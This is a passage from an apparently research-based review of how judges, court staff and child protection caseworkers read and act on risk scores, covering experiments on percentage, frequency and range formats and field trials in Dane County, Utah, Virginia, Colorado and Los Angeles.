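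*Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends full arrays because they keep readers from forgetting the unaffected people and bring their sense of the risk closer to the truth. But in the review, adding a full array to "X in 100" didn't change people's perception of the risk in any of six findings, or their worry in three others. An array therefore seems harmless in a report that already prints "11 in 100," but the report can do without it.

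### What court staff do with the numbers

Clinicians advise on detention, but judges order it, and format has had little effect on judges in experiments. In a dissertation with the same title as the 2002 study, *Communicating violence risk*, 403 US judges each read a hypothetical case of involuntary psychiatric commitment with one message about the person's risk. The message was a plain description, advice on managing the risk, or a prediction given as a category, a probability or a frequency. Predictions led to stricter rulings than the other messages, but no form of prediction led to stricter rulings than another. Judges rated the category as the most useful form of prediction, although it contains the least information.

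The study tested five messages at two risk levels, so only about 40 judges read each version, and 82 percent of those invited didn't reply. It could easily have missed a modest difference between "20 percent" and "20 out of 100." It did detect the influence of judges' legal philosophy and of their fear of releasing someone who then turns violent.

*Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) tested how much seeing a percentage changes an estimate someone has already made. The 200 participants, from four counties, included 24 judges, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 73 probation officers. They read one-page summaries of six real cases and estimated each offender's chance of rearrest within three years. They then saw the offender's risk score and the percentage rearrested at every score from 0 to 14, with the percentage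 for his score highlighted, and estimated again.

| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Drug delivery 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |

The estimates moved toward the printed rate in four cases, but not far. Participants revised only 45 percent of their estimates. In the second drug case, where the printed rate was 26 percent, the average estimate fell by 14 points but was still almost double that rate. The first theft case had the same printed rate, yet participants' final estimates were 19 points higher for the drug offender.

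Participants may have had reasons for this, because the summaries described work, schooling, mental health and drug use, which the score leaves out. A participant could therefore think that this man was riskier than others with his score. Ruback and colleagues also suggest that participants trusted their own expertise, or felt that the score merely repeated facts they had already read. These reasons would apply to any format. Participants saw the percentages in either a table or a bar graph, with more or less detail about how the score was built, and hardly any of these variations made a difference.

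No group in the experiment made a second estimate without seeing the score, so some of the change could come from simply being asked twice. Ruback and colleagues observe that between 28 and 78 percent of participants chose prison, depending on the case, whereas real judges had imprisoned all six offenders. They take this as a sign that risk information doesn't necessarily make sentences harsher, but the evidence is weak because no participants chose sentences without seeing the score.

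*Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of format in pretrial work. In the study, 246 people who work in pretrial courts read descriptions of defendants that varied in four ways: a probability or a frequency, a success rate or a failure rate, high or low risk, and a Black or White defendant. Neither the use of a probability or a frequency nor the use of a success or failure rate changed recommendations for release with or without conditions. Participants were more likely to recommend conditions for high-risk defendants than for low-risk ones when the defendants were White, but not when they were Black.

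Zottola and colleagues conclude that changing the presentation won't do much to increase a tool's influence on release. Their sample was big enough to support this only for large effects. If each person made one recommendation, about 123 saw each format. An experiment that size would detect a difference between 50 and 68 percent about four times in five, but would miss a difference between 50 and 60 percent about two times in three. A ten-point difference would matter a great deal in a busy court. They also compared release with and without conditions, while the clinicians in the 2000 study decided whether to let someone out at all.

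The study compared two ways of stating a single risk, so its null result doesn't apply to a natural-frequency breakdown. Both formats gave absolute risks, so the result also doesn't contradict the case for using absolute risks instead of labels.

### How far the medical evidence carries over

There is far more evidence on format from medicine than from the courts, and its main finding about absolute risk agrees with the experiments on ratios. Patients calculate more accurately from absolute risks, but relative differences more strongly affect how well they think a treatment works and what they intend to do. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, conclude from such conflicts that no format is best for every purpose. A writer has to decide first whether readers should remember a number, compare it with another or feel its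 importance.

The findings about arithmetic probably apply to officials. Counts simplify the same calculation whether the test is for cancer or violence, and they have helped managers and lawyers as well as patients.

Findings about how large a risk feels are less likely to carry over to officials. The review excluded studies of professional audiences and studies on topics outside health. In its second paper, 282 findings on single risks concern perceptions and feelings, and only 67 concern what people did or intended to do. Many of the studies measured only the immediate response.

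Patients and officials also have different things at stake. A patient bears the consequences of wrongly refusing an operation or having one needlessly. A judge bears neither kind of harm, but may be blamed for a release that goes wrong and rarely for an unnecessary detention. In the study of 403 judges, fear of a wrong release affected rulings, but the format of the prediction did not. When researchers compared "X percent" with "X in 100," the wording made a difference to forensic clinicians but not to patients. Experiments with officials are therefore needed to establish how they will respond to each format.

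Some medical findings are still useful here because they concern errors that any reader might make. For example, people rate an event as more likely after reading stories about individuals who experienced it. Case files are full of such stories, and forensic psychologists reacted similarly to vivid wording. A risk report can at least keep descriptions of past violence out of the sentence that gives the probability.

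### Success instead of failure

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends, as a best practice, expressing Public Safety Assessment scores as a likelihood of success, but a court can use the tool without following this advice. Fresno County's one-page explanation, *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, gives a "success rate" of 89 percent for a score of 1 for failure to appear and 85 percent for a score of 2 for new arrest. The older style would express these as an 11 percent chance of missing court and a 15 percent chance of a new arrest.

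One reason to prefer success rates is legal. As the Fresno County page explains, the US Constitution makes release the norm and detention a limited exception, so it makes sense to begin with how likely release is to go well. Some evidence suggests that the wording could also affect decisions. In an experiment by Scurich and John (2011), described by Ruback and colleagues, people chose commitment more often when they read that someone was 26 percent likely to be violent than when they read that he was 74 percent likely to be nonviolent. In four of eight findings from medicine, patients rated a bad outcome as more likely when they read the chance of having it than when they read the chance of avoiding it. The other four found no effect.

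But the study of 246 court staff, who are much closer to the intended readers, detected no effect. Success rates may make less difference to people who see pretrial cases every week and can easily subtract 89 from 100. Or the difference may have been too small for the study to detect.

Success rates can obscure differences in risk when the event is rare. In Harris County, about 90 percent of people with the violence flag had no new violent arrest, compared with about 96 percent of people without it. Those numbers look similar, although the flagged group's risk was nearly three times as high. Failure rates of 10 and 4 percent make the difference plain but draw attention away from the 90 percent of flagged people who had no such arrest. To avoid having to choose which way to sway the judge, an agency can give both rates in one sentence: "Of 100 people with this flag, 10 have a new violent arrest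 and 90 do not."

The recommended practice also gives no number where judges most need one, because it still reports the violence score only as a flag. A judge can thus read that a defendant has an 85 percent chance of avoiding arrest and see a violence flag beside it with no rate. The judge might well suppose that the defendant's chance of avoiding a violent arrest is lower than 85 percent, when it is probably higher.

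Two success rates can't simply be combined, either. If 89 percent of people come to court and 85 percent avoid arrest, the share who do both could be anywhere from 74 to 85 percent, depending on how often the same people fail at both. A court that wants to know how many people get through the pretrial period without missing court or being arrested has to count those people directly.

### Ranges

A single percentage can look more certain than it is. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025) tested whether giving a range instead changes decisions. 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defense attorneys read about cases with a stated risk of 30, 40 or 50 percent, or "30%–50%." The presentation made no difference to release decisions. Participants either interpreted the number in their own way or applied their own criteria, and the study recommends more training.

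These risks are far above the 3 to 8 percent typical for violent rearrest, so the experiment doesn't show how officials would treat "1 to 9 percent." The medical evidence doesn't help much. In five of 12 comparisons with a single figure, showing uncertainty made the risk seem higher or more worrying. The other seven found no difference. In one further study, a wide interval made a risk seem higher and a narrow one did not. That effect would be perverse in court, because the defendants the agency knows least about have the widest intervals and would seem riskier as a result.

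Ranges are also ambiguous. "Between 30 and 50 percent" could mean that researchers don't know the exact rate, or that people with this score have different risks, some 30 percent and others 50. A judge who reads it the second way may look for signs that the defendant belongs at the top of the range, and will usually find some in the file.

Even so, leaving out the uncertainty can be seriously misleading. The 29 percent rate for Fulton County's highest violence score comes from only seven people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 64 percent. If a report instead prints "2 of the 7 people released with this score", a judge can see how few people the rate is based on without knowing any statistics.

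## How judges use risk scores

Participants in the experiments on format could take their time over a case, but a judge setting bail usually has only a few minutes, has to listen to two lawyers during them, and has many more cases to hear.

### In the courtroom

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to leave jail before trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how these hearings worked during a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment. Each morning, county staff looked up the records of 15 to 30 people in the jail. For cases in the half of the trial that used the tool, they printed a report for the commissioner and the lawyers. The afternoon session covered 20 to 40 people at 3 to 7 minutes each. The commissioner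 glanced again at the charges and the police affidavit, the prosecutor and public defender spoke, and the defendant usually said nothing.

According to Imai and colleagues, the report lists the scores, the violence flag, the facts behind them, the events in the person's record and a recommendation. Each county writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations, so the same scores can lead to different advice. The list doesn't include the percentage of people with a given score who are arrested again.

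Dane County judges could also consult the report when they later reviewed someone's bail, but few did. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, looked at the two scores and the events behind them. He paid little attention to the violence flag because he didn't know how the tool calculated it.

Hearings are just as quick elsewhere. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. In these courts, a pretrial officer presents the score, the lawyers summarize the evidence and argue for an outcome, and the judge rules. Court staff said a hearing could take from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and most often took five. One judge said, "I get handed the reports as the case is being called."

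*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes the tool Virginia judges use when sentencing people convicted of certain drug and property felonies whom the sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison. A worksheet adds up points for factors such as age, gender and past convictions, and the judge gets the total and a recommendation. If the total is below a cutoff, the worksheet recommends an alternative such as probation or treatment. Otherwise the guidelines' term stands.

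Judges can usually depart from a recommendation without much explanation. A Virginia judge who imprisons someone the worksheet rates as low risk is still complying with the guidelines, and so doesn't have to give a reason. Kentucky required written reasons from judges who set cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but some just wrote "flight risk" or "danger." In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from release recommendations up to 66 percent of the time. The appeals court declined to require written reasons because the county would have had to produce 50,000 opinions a year.

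### Why judges follow a score or set it aside

The judges Esthappan interviewed relied on scores most when they were short of time. One described running into court without having read the file and skipping to the section with the score. Another found very high and very low scores useful but found those in the middle of little use.

The judges set scores aside when the scores didn't match their own view of the charge. One judge dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because it came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who was accused of a violent felony involving a high-capacity gun magazine. It was reasonable to consider the weapon, since the score left it out. But a judge who hears only "low risk" can do little except accept or reject the label. A judge who knew that, say, 4 in 100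 people with this score were rearrested for a violent offense could consider how much the weapon raised that number.

Publicity also affects these decisions. Judges in one county worried about ending up in the newspaper if they released someone who then hurt somebody. They faced no similar scrutiny for detaining someone harmless. Esthappan cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became more likely to overrule scores in the harsher direction after a highly visible event, such as another released defendant's arrest for a violent crime, even though one such arrest is almost no evidence about the base rate.

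Judges can also use a score to protect themselves from criticism. One judge told Esthappan that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision the victim opposed. Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to legitimize punitive decisions, although this judge seems to have cited the score to justify leniency. Interviews show how judges explain their decisions, so they can't establish how often a score changed a decision.

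### What happened when judges started seeing scores

On January 14, 2013, Travis County, Texas, which had used no research-based risk score, began scoring more than 75 percent of the people booked into its jail. The county hadn't announced the date, so people arrested just before and just after it should have been similar. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares the two groups. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial didn't increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

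According to an earlier version of the paper by Sloan and colleagues, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and assigned a low, moderate or high risk category. The officer often also made a recommendation, and passed it on to the judge if it was for release. The judges may therefore have been responding more to the officer's advice than to the score.

The Dane County trial is a stronger test because chance determined which cases came with a report. It ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest analysis, uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The commissioner's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the report and 24 percent of cases with it.

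The Utah trial by Imai and colleagues also varied whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, and covered 9,855 cases. The judges decided without a hearing or lawyers, using only a file with the charges and the arresting officer's statement, and whatever they found by searching the defendant's record online. The table shows the share of people released without cash bail, calculated from the Utah figures and from the Dane County counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues.

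| | Tool recommended release without bail | Tool recommended otherwise | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, no report | 85% | 57% | 75% |
| Dane County, with report | 89% | 48% | 74% |
| Utah, no report | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Utah, with report | 28% | 16% | 24% |

In Dane County, the report changed which defendants had to pay bail but hardly changed the number who did. In Utah, it raised the share released without bail by about five percentage points, far too large an increase to be chance in a trial of this size. The share arrested or cited again within two years was about 16 percent without the report and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

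The same tool's advice was harsher than the commissioner's usual practice in Dane County and much more lenient than the judges' in Utah. Without the report, the commissioner required cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while the tool recommended it in 36 percent. Utah judges refused release without bail in 82 percent of cases, while the tool advised against such release in about 34 percent. The effect of showing judges a score therefore depends on their previous practice and on how the county turns scores into advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that in Dane County, seeing the score made decisions more lenient for women and barely affected those for men.

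Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the report made the commissioner's decisions more accurate. They counted it as an error if the commissioner released someone without bail and that person was then arrested, or required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, so they couldn't measure the error rate either with the report or without it. They could still measure the difference between the two rates, because random assignment should give both groups the same share of people who would not be arrested if released. If the commissioner released fewer of these people in one group, more of them must have faced cash bail there.

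The study found no significant difference in errors. Following the tool automatically would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the commissioner. The data clearly favored the commissioner if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest, and were inconclusive below that.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which are similar. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, the commissioner released 45 percent without cash bail when the report was available and 58 percent when it wasn't. But 28 percent of all cases with a report led to a new arrest or citation, compared with 27 percent of those without. Violence, missed hearings and days in jail didn't differ significantly either.

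Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the scores were poor at separating people by risk in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. The other is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. They estimate that it keeps only about 5 percent of defendants from missing court or offending. If so, even a score that judges understood perfectly could have prevented few arrests or missed hearings, though it could still have spared some harmless people from paying bail or staying in jail.

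*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The field studies in Travis County, Dane County and Utah don't show whether better presentation would increase those effects, because researchers compared decisions made with and without a score and didn't vary how it was displayed. Judges got categories, numbers from 1 to 6 and recommendations, so a weak response to these isn't evidence that judges would respond weakly to a frequency such as "11 in 100".

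### Earlier results from Kentucky and Virginia

The effect of risk assessment had faded in Kentucky before it did in Travis County. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to use risk assessment before trial, and in 2013 the state's Supreme Court adopted the Public Safety Assessment and told judges to speed up the release of people at low to moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's analysis of more than 1.5 million cases from 2009 to 2016, described by Garrett and Monahan, found that release rates jumped after each change and then declined as judges returned to their old habits. By 2015, release rates were lower than before the 2011 law. Pretrial arrests hardly changed, but missed court dates increased.

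In Virginia, Garrett and Monahan found that judges often didn't follow the state's risk worksheet. Of the 3,396 people rated low risk in the 2016 fiscal year, 42 percent got an alternative sentence, as did 23 percent of those rated higher risk. Some judges gave alternatives to 7 percent of their low-risk offenders, others to 85 percent. Judges can't tell from a points total how much safer the low-risk group is. When the state checked the worksheet in 2012, courts had convicted 12 percent of low-risk drug offenders of another felony within three years of release, compared with 44 percent of higher-risk ones.

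A 2018 American Constitution Society report on two states also found wide variation among judges. The tools there had little or no effect on incarceration, even though they recommended less of it for many defendants. In a 2019 draft described by Garrett and Monahan, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia's tool had no effect on reoffending. The tool didn't increase racial disparities overall, but disparities were larger in districts where judges relied on it more.

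Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought judges should consider the risk of another crime when sentencing drug and property offenders. About half always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third usually did. About a third said they relied mainly on their own experience to judge risk. One judge compared using the tool to visiting psychics and wrote, "Frankly, I pay very little attention to the [risk assessment] worksheets."

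Seven in ten judges rated the local alternatives as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more alternatives would change their sentences. In the sentencing data, judges in districts with more treatment services did give more alternative sentences.

Garrett and Monahan advise courts to present risk in a form that judges can understand, give judges more structure for using it, and keep monitoring what they do with it. Training could also improve, since new judges got two slides on the tool. To add structure, courts could require judges to explain in writing why they didn't give a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten judges thought this would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it, some because of the extra paperwork. The study didn't test whether a clearer display would change sentences.

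### Why the effects are small

A judge may discount a score, misread it, or understand it and decide on other grounds. Researchers could tell these apart by asking judges to estimate the risk before and after they see the score. If the estimate doesn't change, the judge has discounted the score. If it changes to the wrong number, the judge has misread the score. If the estimate is right but the decision stays the same, the judge has decided on other grounds. None of the field studies recorded judges' estimates, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

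Discounting risk scores is the easiest response to document, because judges admit to it. Sometimes it is sensible. If scores in Dane County distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people as poorly as Danser and colleagues suspect, the commissioner was right to give them little weight. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the report was worth showing only when a defendant had a violence flag and fairly high scores for missed court and new arrest, and even then the gain in accuracy was small.

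The trial's design may have encouraged the judge to discount the score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part, and that this judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Someone who wants to treat all cases consistently may ignore information that is missing from half of them. In that case, the trial would underestimate the effect of showing a score every time. Dane County started printing reports for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, but without a comparison group it is hard to know what difference that made.

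Raji and Liu also model a judge who responds less to a tool after seeing it make mistakes. They cite hospital research in which even a small number of bad warnings could make clinicians tire of alerts. The same could easily happen with violence flags. A judge who sees that most flagged people are not rearrested for violence may decide the flag is useless, even though flagged people are at higher risk than others. Telling judges in advance the expected rate of violent rearrest among flagged people might prevent this.

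There is less direct evidence that judges misread scores, but they do make base-rate errors. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave US federal magistrate judges a problem in which a barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures someone. Barrels break loose 90 percent of the time when workers secure them negligently and 1 percent of the time when workers secure them properly, but workers are negligent with only 1 barrel in 1,000. Of 100,000 barrels, 90 negligently secured ones and 999 properly secured ones would break loose, so the chance that negligence caused the accident is about 8 percent. About 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25 percent, and about as many chose 76 to 100 percent.

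The same problem is harder for a judge who sees a violence flag without a percentage, because the report leaves out the numbers needed to solve it.

A judge could also misuse a score by treating it as evidence of guilt. US courts generally keep risk assessments out of the guilt stage of a trial, but in Belgium and the Netherlands they can be in the case file from the start. *Justice at Risk?* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 604 students and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service. Participants read about an assault with weak evidence and a defendant who denied it. The file rated his risk of reoffending as low or high, or didn't mention it. The risk label had no effect on the share of guilty verdicts or on how participants rated the evidence. But they found the denial more credible when the man was labelled "low risk," and people who found it more credible were less likely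 to convict. The participants weren't judges and saw only labels, so it's unclear how a judge would react to a percentage.

The last explanation is that judges have aims besides preventing crime. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Being young raises a defendant's score, but it can also shorten the sentence, because courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a second chance may have understood the risk well, and showing that judge a more accurate percentage wouldn't resolve the conflict between risk and blame.

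The law can also limit how much weight a risk should get. In Wisconsin, a commissioner who decides to set cash bail can require only the amount needed to make the defendant come to court. The choice between cash and release in Dane County therefore depended mainly on the risk of a missed hearing, and there were good legal reasons to give a violence flag little weight. At sentencing, some judges reject risk as a basis for punishment because they think the sentence should fit the crime. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (Martínez-Garay, 2023) describes the opposite approach, in which the offender's level of risk is the main criterion for choosing a sentence.

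Showing people a risk score can change how much weight they give to risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions. People who saw a risk assessment made more accurate predictions, but in the pretrial cases they also became more sensitive to increases in risk when deciding whom to release, which counteracted the potential benefit of the better predictions. If judges react the same way, printing "11 in 100" could correct an exaggerated fear of violence but also lead them to give less weight to the job or home a defendant would lose in jail.

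## How child protection and benefits caseworkers use risk scores

Unlike judges, child protection workers who use risk scores hear from no lawyer for the family, can investigate only some of the families reported to them, and often decide in teams. In one Colorado county, showing workers a score seems to have kept some children out of the hospital, a clearer benefit than the court trials in Dane County and Utah found.

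### A trial with 4,681 children

Grimon and Mills ran the Colorado trial from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers went through the latest calls to the county's hotline. For each family, the team heard the call notes, looked up the family's history and had to agree on whether to send an investigator. The teams sent an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. Many of the other families never learned that anyone had reported them.

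The researchers randomly chose which households' scores teams could see. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The score forecasts removal within two years and has an AUC of 0.76. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, and it does not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of the information it uses.

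Caseworkers were trained not to decide on the score alone. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. It also rules out an investigation when the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score.

The screen most prominently displayed the household's highest score, on a scale of 1 to 20. A small chart in the corner showed the chance of removal, which is 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at 20. Workers knew that the chance rises steeply near the top of the scale, but they seem to have discussed only the score in their meetings.

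Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which don't depend on what caseworkers write down. Their harm index averages six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The last column shows how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
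| Harm index | Average set to 0 | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 4.6% |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | 21% lower | 6.8% |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.08 | 44% lower | 6.3% |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.54 | 13% lower | 11.2% |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | 60% lower | 0.4% |

The evidence is promising but not strong. All six components of the index fell, but none of the declines was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst 1 percent. A plain count of the relevant hospital visits fell by 13 percent, and chance alone would produce a difference that large one time in ten. But the tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children whose teams should have seen a score, and those children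 fared about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

The trial detected no effect on removals, but it would have caught a 15 percent change only about one time in five.

### How the score may have helped

Workers who had the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate within each level of risk. They did not investigate more families overall or more high-scoring children. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later hospital records showed less harm if the team had seen a score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6 percent when it did not.

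Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus on the current allegation and what had changed. When the score was available, the teams' notes more often contained words such as "new," "prior" and "immediate," and more often mentioned siblings or custody. Each increase was about four percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted 15 minutes or more.

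This explanation is plausible, but the notes varied a lot in detail, and counting words is a crude measure of what a team was thinking. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have drawn attention to the family's history.

A stricter rule, such as Allegheny County's default of investigating many of the highest-scoring families, might not have helped much in Colorado. Children there who scored 20 but were not investigated later had a harm index about 0.6 standard deviations above average if the team had decided without the score, and about 0.1 above if the team had seen it. Workers who saw the score but were free to disagree with it were therefore already finding most of the endangered children an automatic rule would have caught.

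Grimon and Mills note that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, so an unnecessary one can also harm a family. Of the children it investigated, the agency placed only about 3 percent in foster care within 90 days, although some of the other families may have needed the help an investigation can bring.

It is hard to know how far these results apply elsewhere. The county's population is 92 percent white, and the trial included only 170 Black children. When teams did not see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. When they saw it, the rates were similar. This could be important, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. A hotline worker deciding alone might also use the score differently from a team.

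### Would a percentage have worked better?

Every team that saw a score in the trial had the same display, including the chart of removal rates, so the results can't show whether workers would have chosen better with "14 in 100" in large type. They do suggest that workers give little attention to a percentage in the corner of a screen when there is a simpler number above it.

A rank also suited the decision about whom to investigate, since the teams investigated only about three families in ten. The absolute risk would matter more at the next stage, when an official considers removing a child. Investigators didn't have access to the tool, so the trial provides no evidence about that decision.

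The percentage on this screen would be a poor guide to removal because it predicts what the agency itself will do. A judge who treated "48 percent" as a reason to remove a child would be using the agency's past removals to justify another one. A family could also have a high score partly because officials had watched it closely for years. A display meant for removal decisions would have to show the chance of serious harm to the child, which is harder to measure.

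Comparing two ways of displaying the score would take a much larger trial. With 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills could only just detect the effect of having the score at all. To detect an effect half that size, researchers would need about four times as many children, or nearly 19,000.

### Catching a wrong score

Experience in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also suggests that workers should be free to disagree with a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the county's hotline, where workers have hundreds of pieces of data about the people named in each call. The county introduced its score because workers found it hard to use so much data systematically.

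The software miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child protection, so some scores were wrong. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers could still see the correct records and made better-informed decisions by taking them into account. The summary contrasts this with two common failures, in which people trust a tool too much and miss its errors, or stop trusting it altogether after seeing a few errors.

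The workers could catch this mistake because the right information was in another part of the system. A wrong base rate would be much harder to catch, because a family's file can show that the software missed an earlier report but not how many of 100 similar children will come to harm.

Parents are even less likely to notice an error. In an Associated Press (2022) investigation of these tools, one critic said that many people didn't know the county used the score, and that families should have a right to all the information in their file.

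### What "high risk" meant in Los Angeles

In August 2016 an 11-year-old boy, Yonatan A., died in Los Angeles County, allegedly killed by his mother. The county had investigated the family four times during his life, and each time a tool called Structured Decision Making had rated the family high risk. The county's board then ordered a review of the tool. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, reported the results.

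Every county in California uses Structured Decision Making®, a tool in which caseworkers answer questions about a family and get a risk level. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017) gives the statewide rates for each level.

| Risk level | New investigation within 18 months | Confirmed maltreatment within 18 months | Child removed within 18 months |
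|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

The "very high" risk label is a forecast that someone will report the family again. About half of the families with this label had a new investigation, 23 in 100 had confirmed maltreatment, and 13 in 100 had a child removed. A caseworker who took the label to mean a risk of serious injury or death would greatly overestimate that risk.

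Nash wrote that the tool seemed to have "got it right" about Yonatan's family. The tool correctly predicted that the agency would hear about the family again, but it did not predict Yonatan's death. It gave the same rating to many families whose children survived.

The review also found that, of 254 children who died, 142 had a high or very high rating. The ratings therefore had a sensitivity of 56 percent, but how strong a warning they gave also depends on how many other families had the same ratings. Nash acknowledged that studying only cases with bad outcomes limited the conclusions.

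Many caseworkers gave the ratings little weight. Some told Nash's office that they filled in the form after deciding, because they "have to." The review covered children who had died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident. Among those rated high or very high risk, workers had opened a case for 304 of the 471 with a confirmed allegation, but for only 5 of the 167 without one. They were acting on evidence of what had already happened, even though the tool's manual recommends opening a case for high-risk families whatever the investigation finds.

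### Predicting the worst cases

Los Angeles County had also tested AURA, a tool that the software company SAS built with the county to predict the worst outcomes directly. It gave each child a score from 0 to 1,000, and 800 or more meant the highest risk. LAist, a local news site, reported the company's claim that the tool accurately identified the most serious cases 76 percent of the time.

Nash reports that AURA correctly flagged 171 children but also gave high scores to 3,829 who did not have the predicted outcome, so only about 4 percent of its flags were correct.

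Both figures can be true, because the 76 percent is probably AURA's sensitivity. If that figure comes from the same test, about 225 children suffered the outcome and AURA flagged 171 of them. An official who heard only "76 percent" could easily have thought that three-quarters of the flagged children were in grave danger.

AURA's false alarms harmed no families, because the county never put the tool into use. If it had, social workers could have made urgent visits to thousands of families over a danger that never materialized. Nash also worried that so many false alarms would overwhelm the agency, which could slow its response to the 171.

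The county later chose a use in which mistakes do less damage. Its next tool, launched in three offices in August 2021, sorts open investigations so that the most serious get extra support (Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services, *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot*, 2022). A false alarm brings more attention to a family already under investigation but doesn't start a new investigation. This difference affects many people, because in 2023 the county's hotline assessed more than 193,000 allegations, which led to more than 42,000 investigations (Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services, 2024).

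Illinois went further than Los Angeles and put such a tool into use. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects supplied the state with Rapid Safety Feedback, which compared current cases with past cases in which children had died or suffered severe maltreatment. Gizmodo, summarizing a Chicago Tribune investigation, reported that the tool gave 4,100 children a "90 percent" probability of death or serious injury within two years and 369 a "100 percent" chance. If the 90 percent figure had been correct, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured. The tool had not flagged Itachi Boyle or Semaj Crosby, two children under the age of two who died after repeated allegations of abuse.

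In its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects explained that the percentages showed how closely a child's case matched historical cases and were never meant to be probabilities. It admitted that the wording on the state's website for staff had been confusing, and said it had corrected it. It also blamed errors in the data Illinois had supplied.

A caseworker who reads a child's resemblance to past victims as a probability of death makes the same mistake as the psychology students who predicted Tom W.'s field of study from his resemblance to a stereotype and neglected base rates. In Illinois, the caseworker's screen already presented the resemblance as a probability of death.

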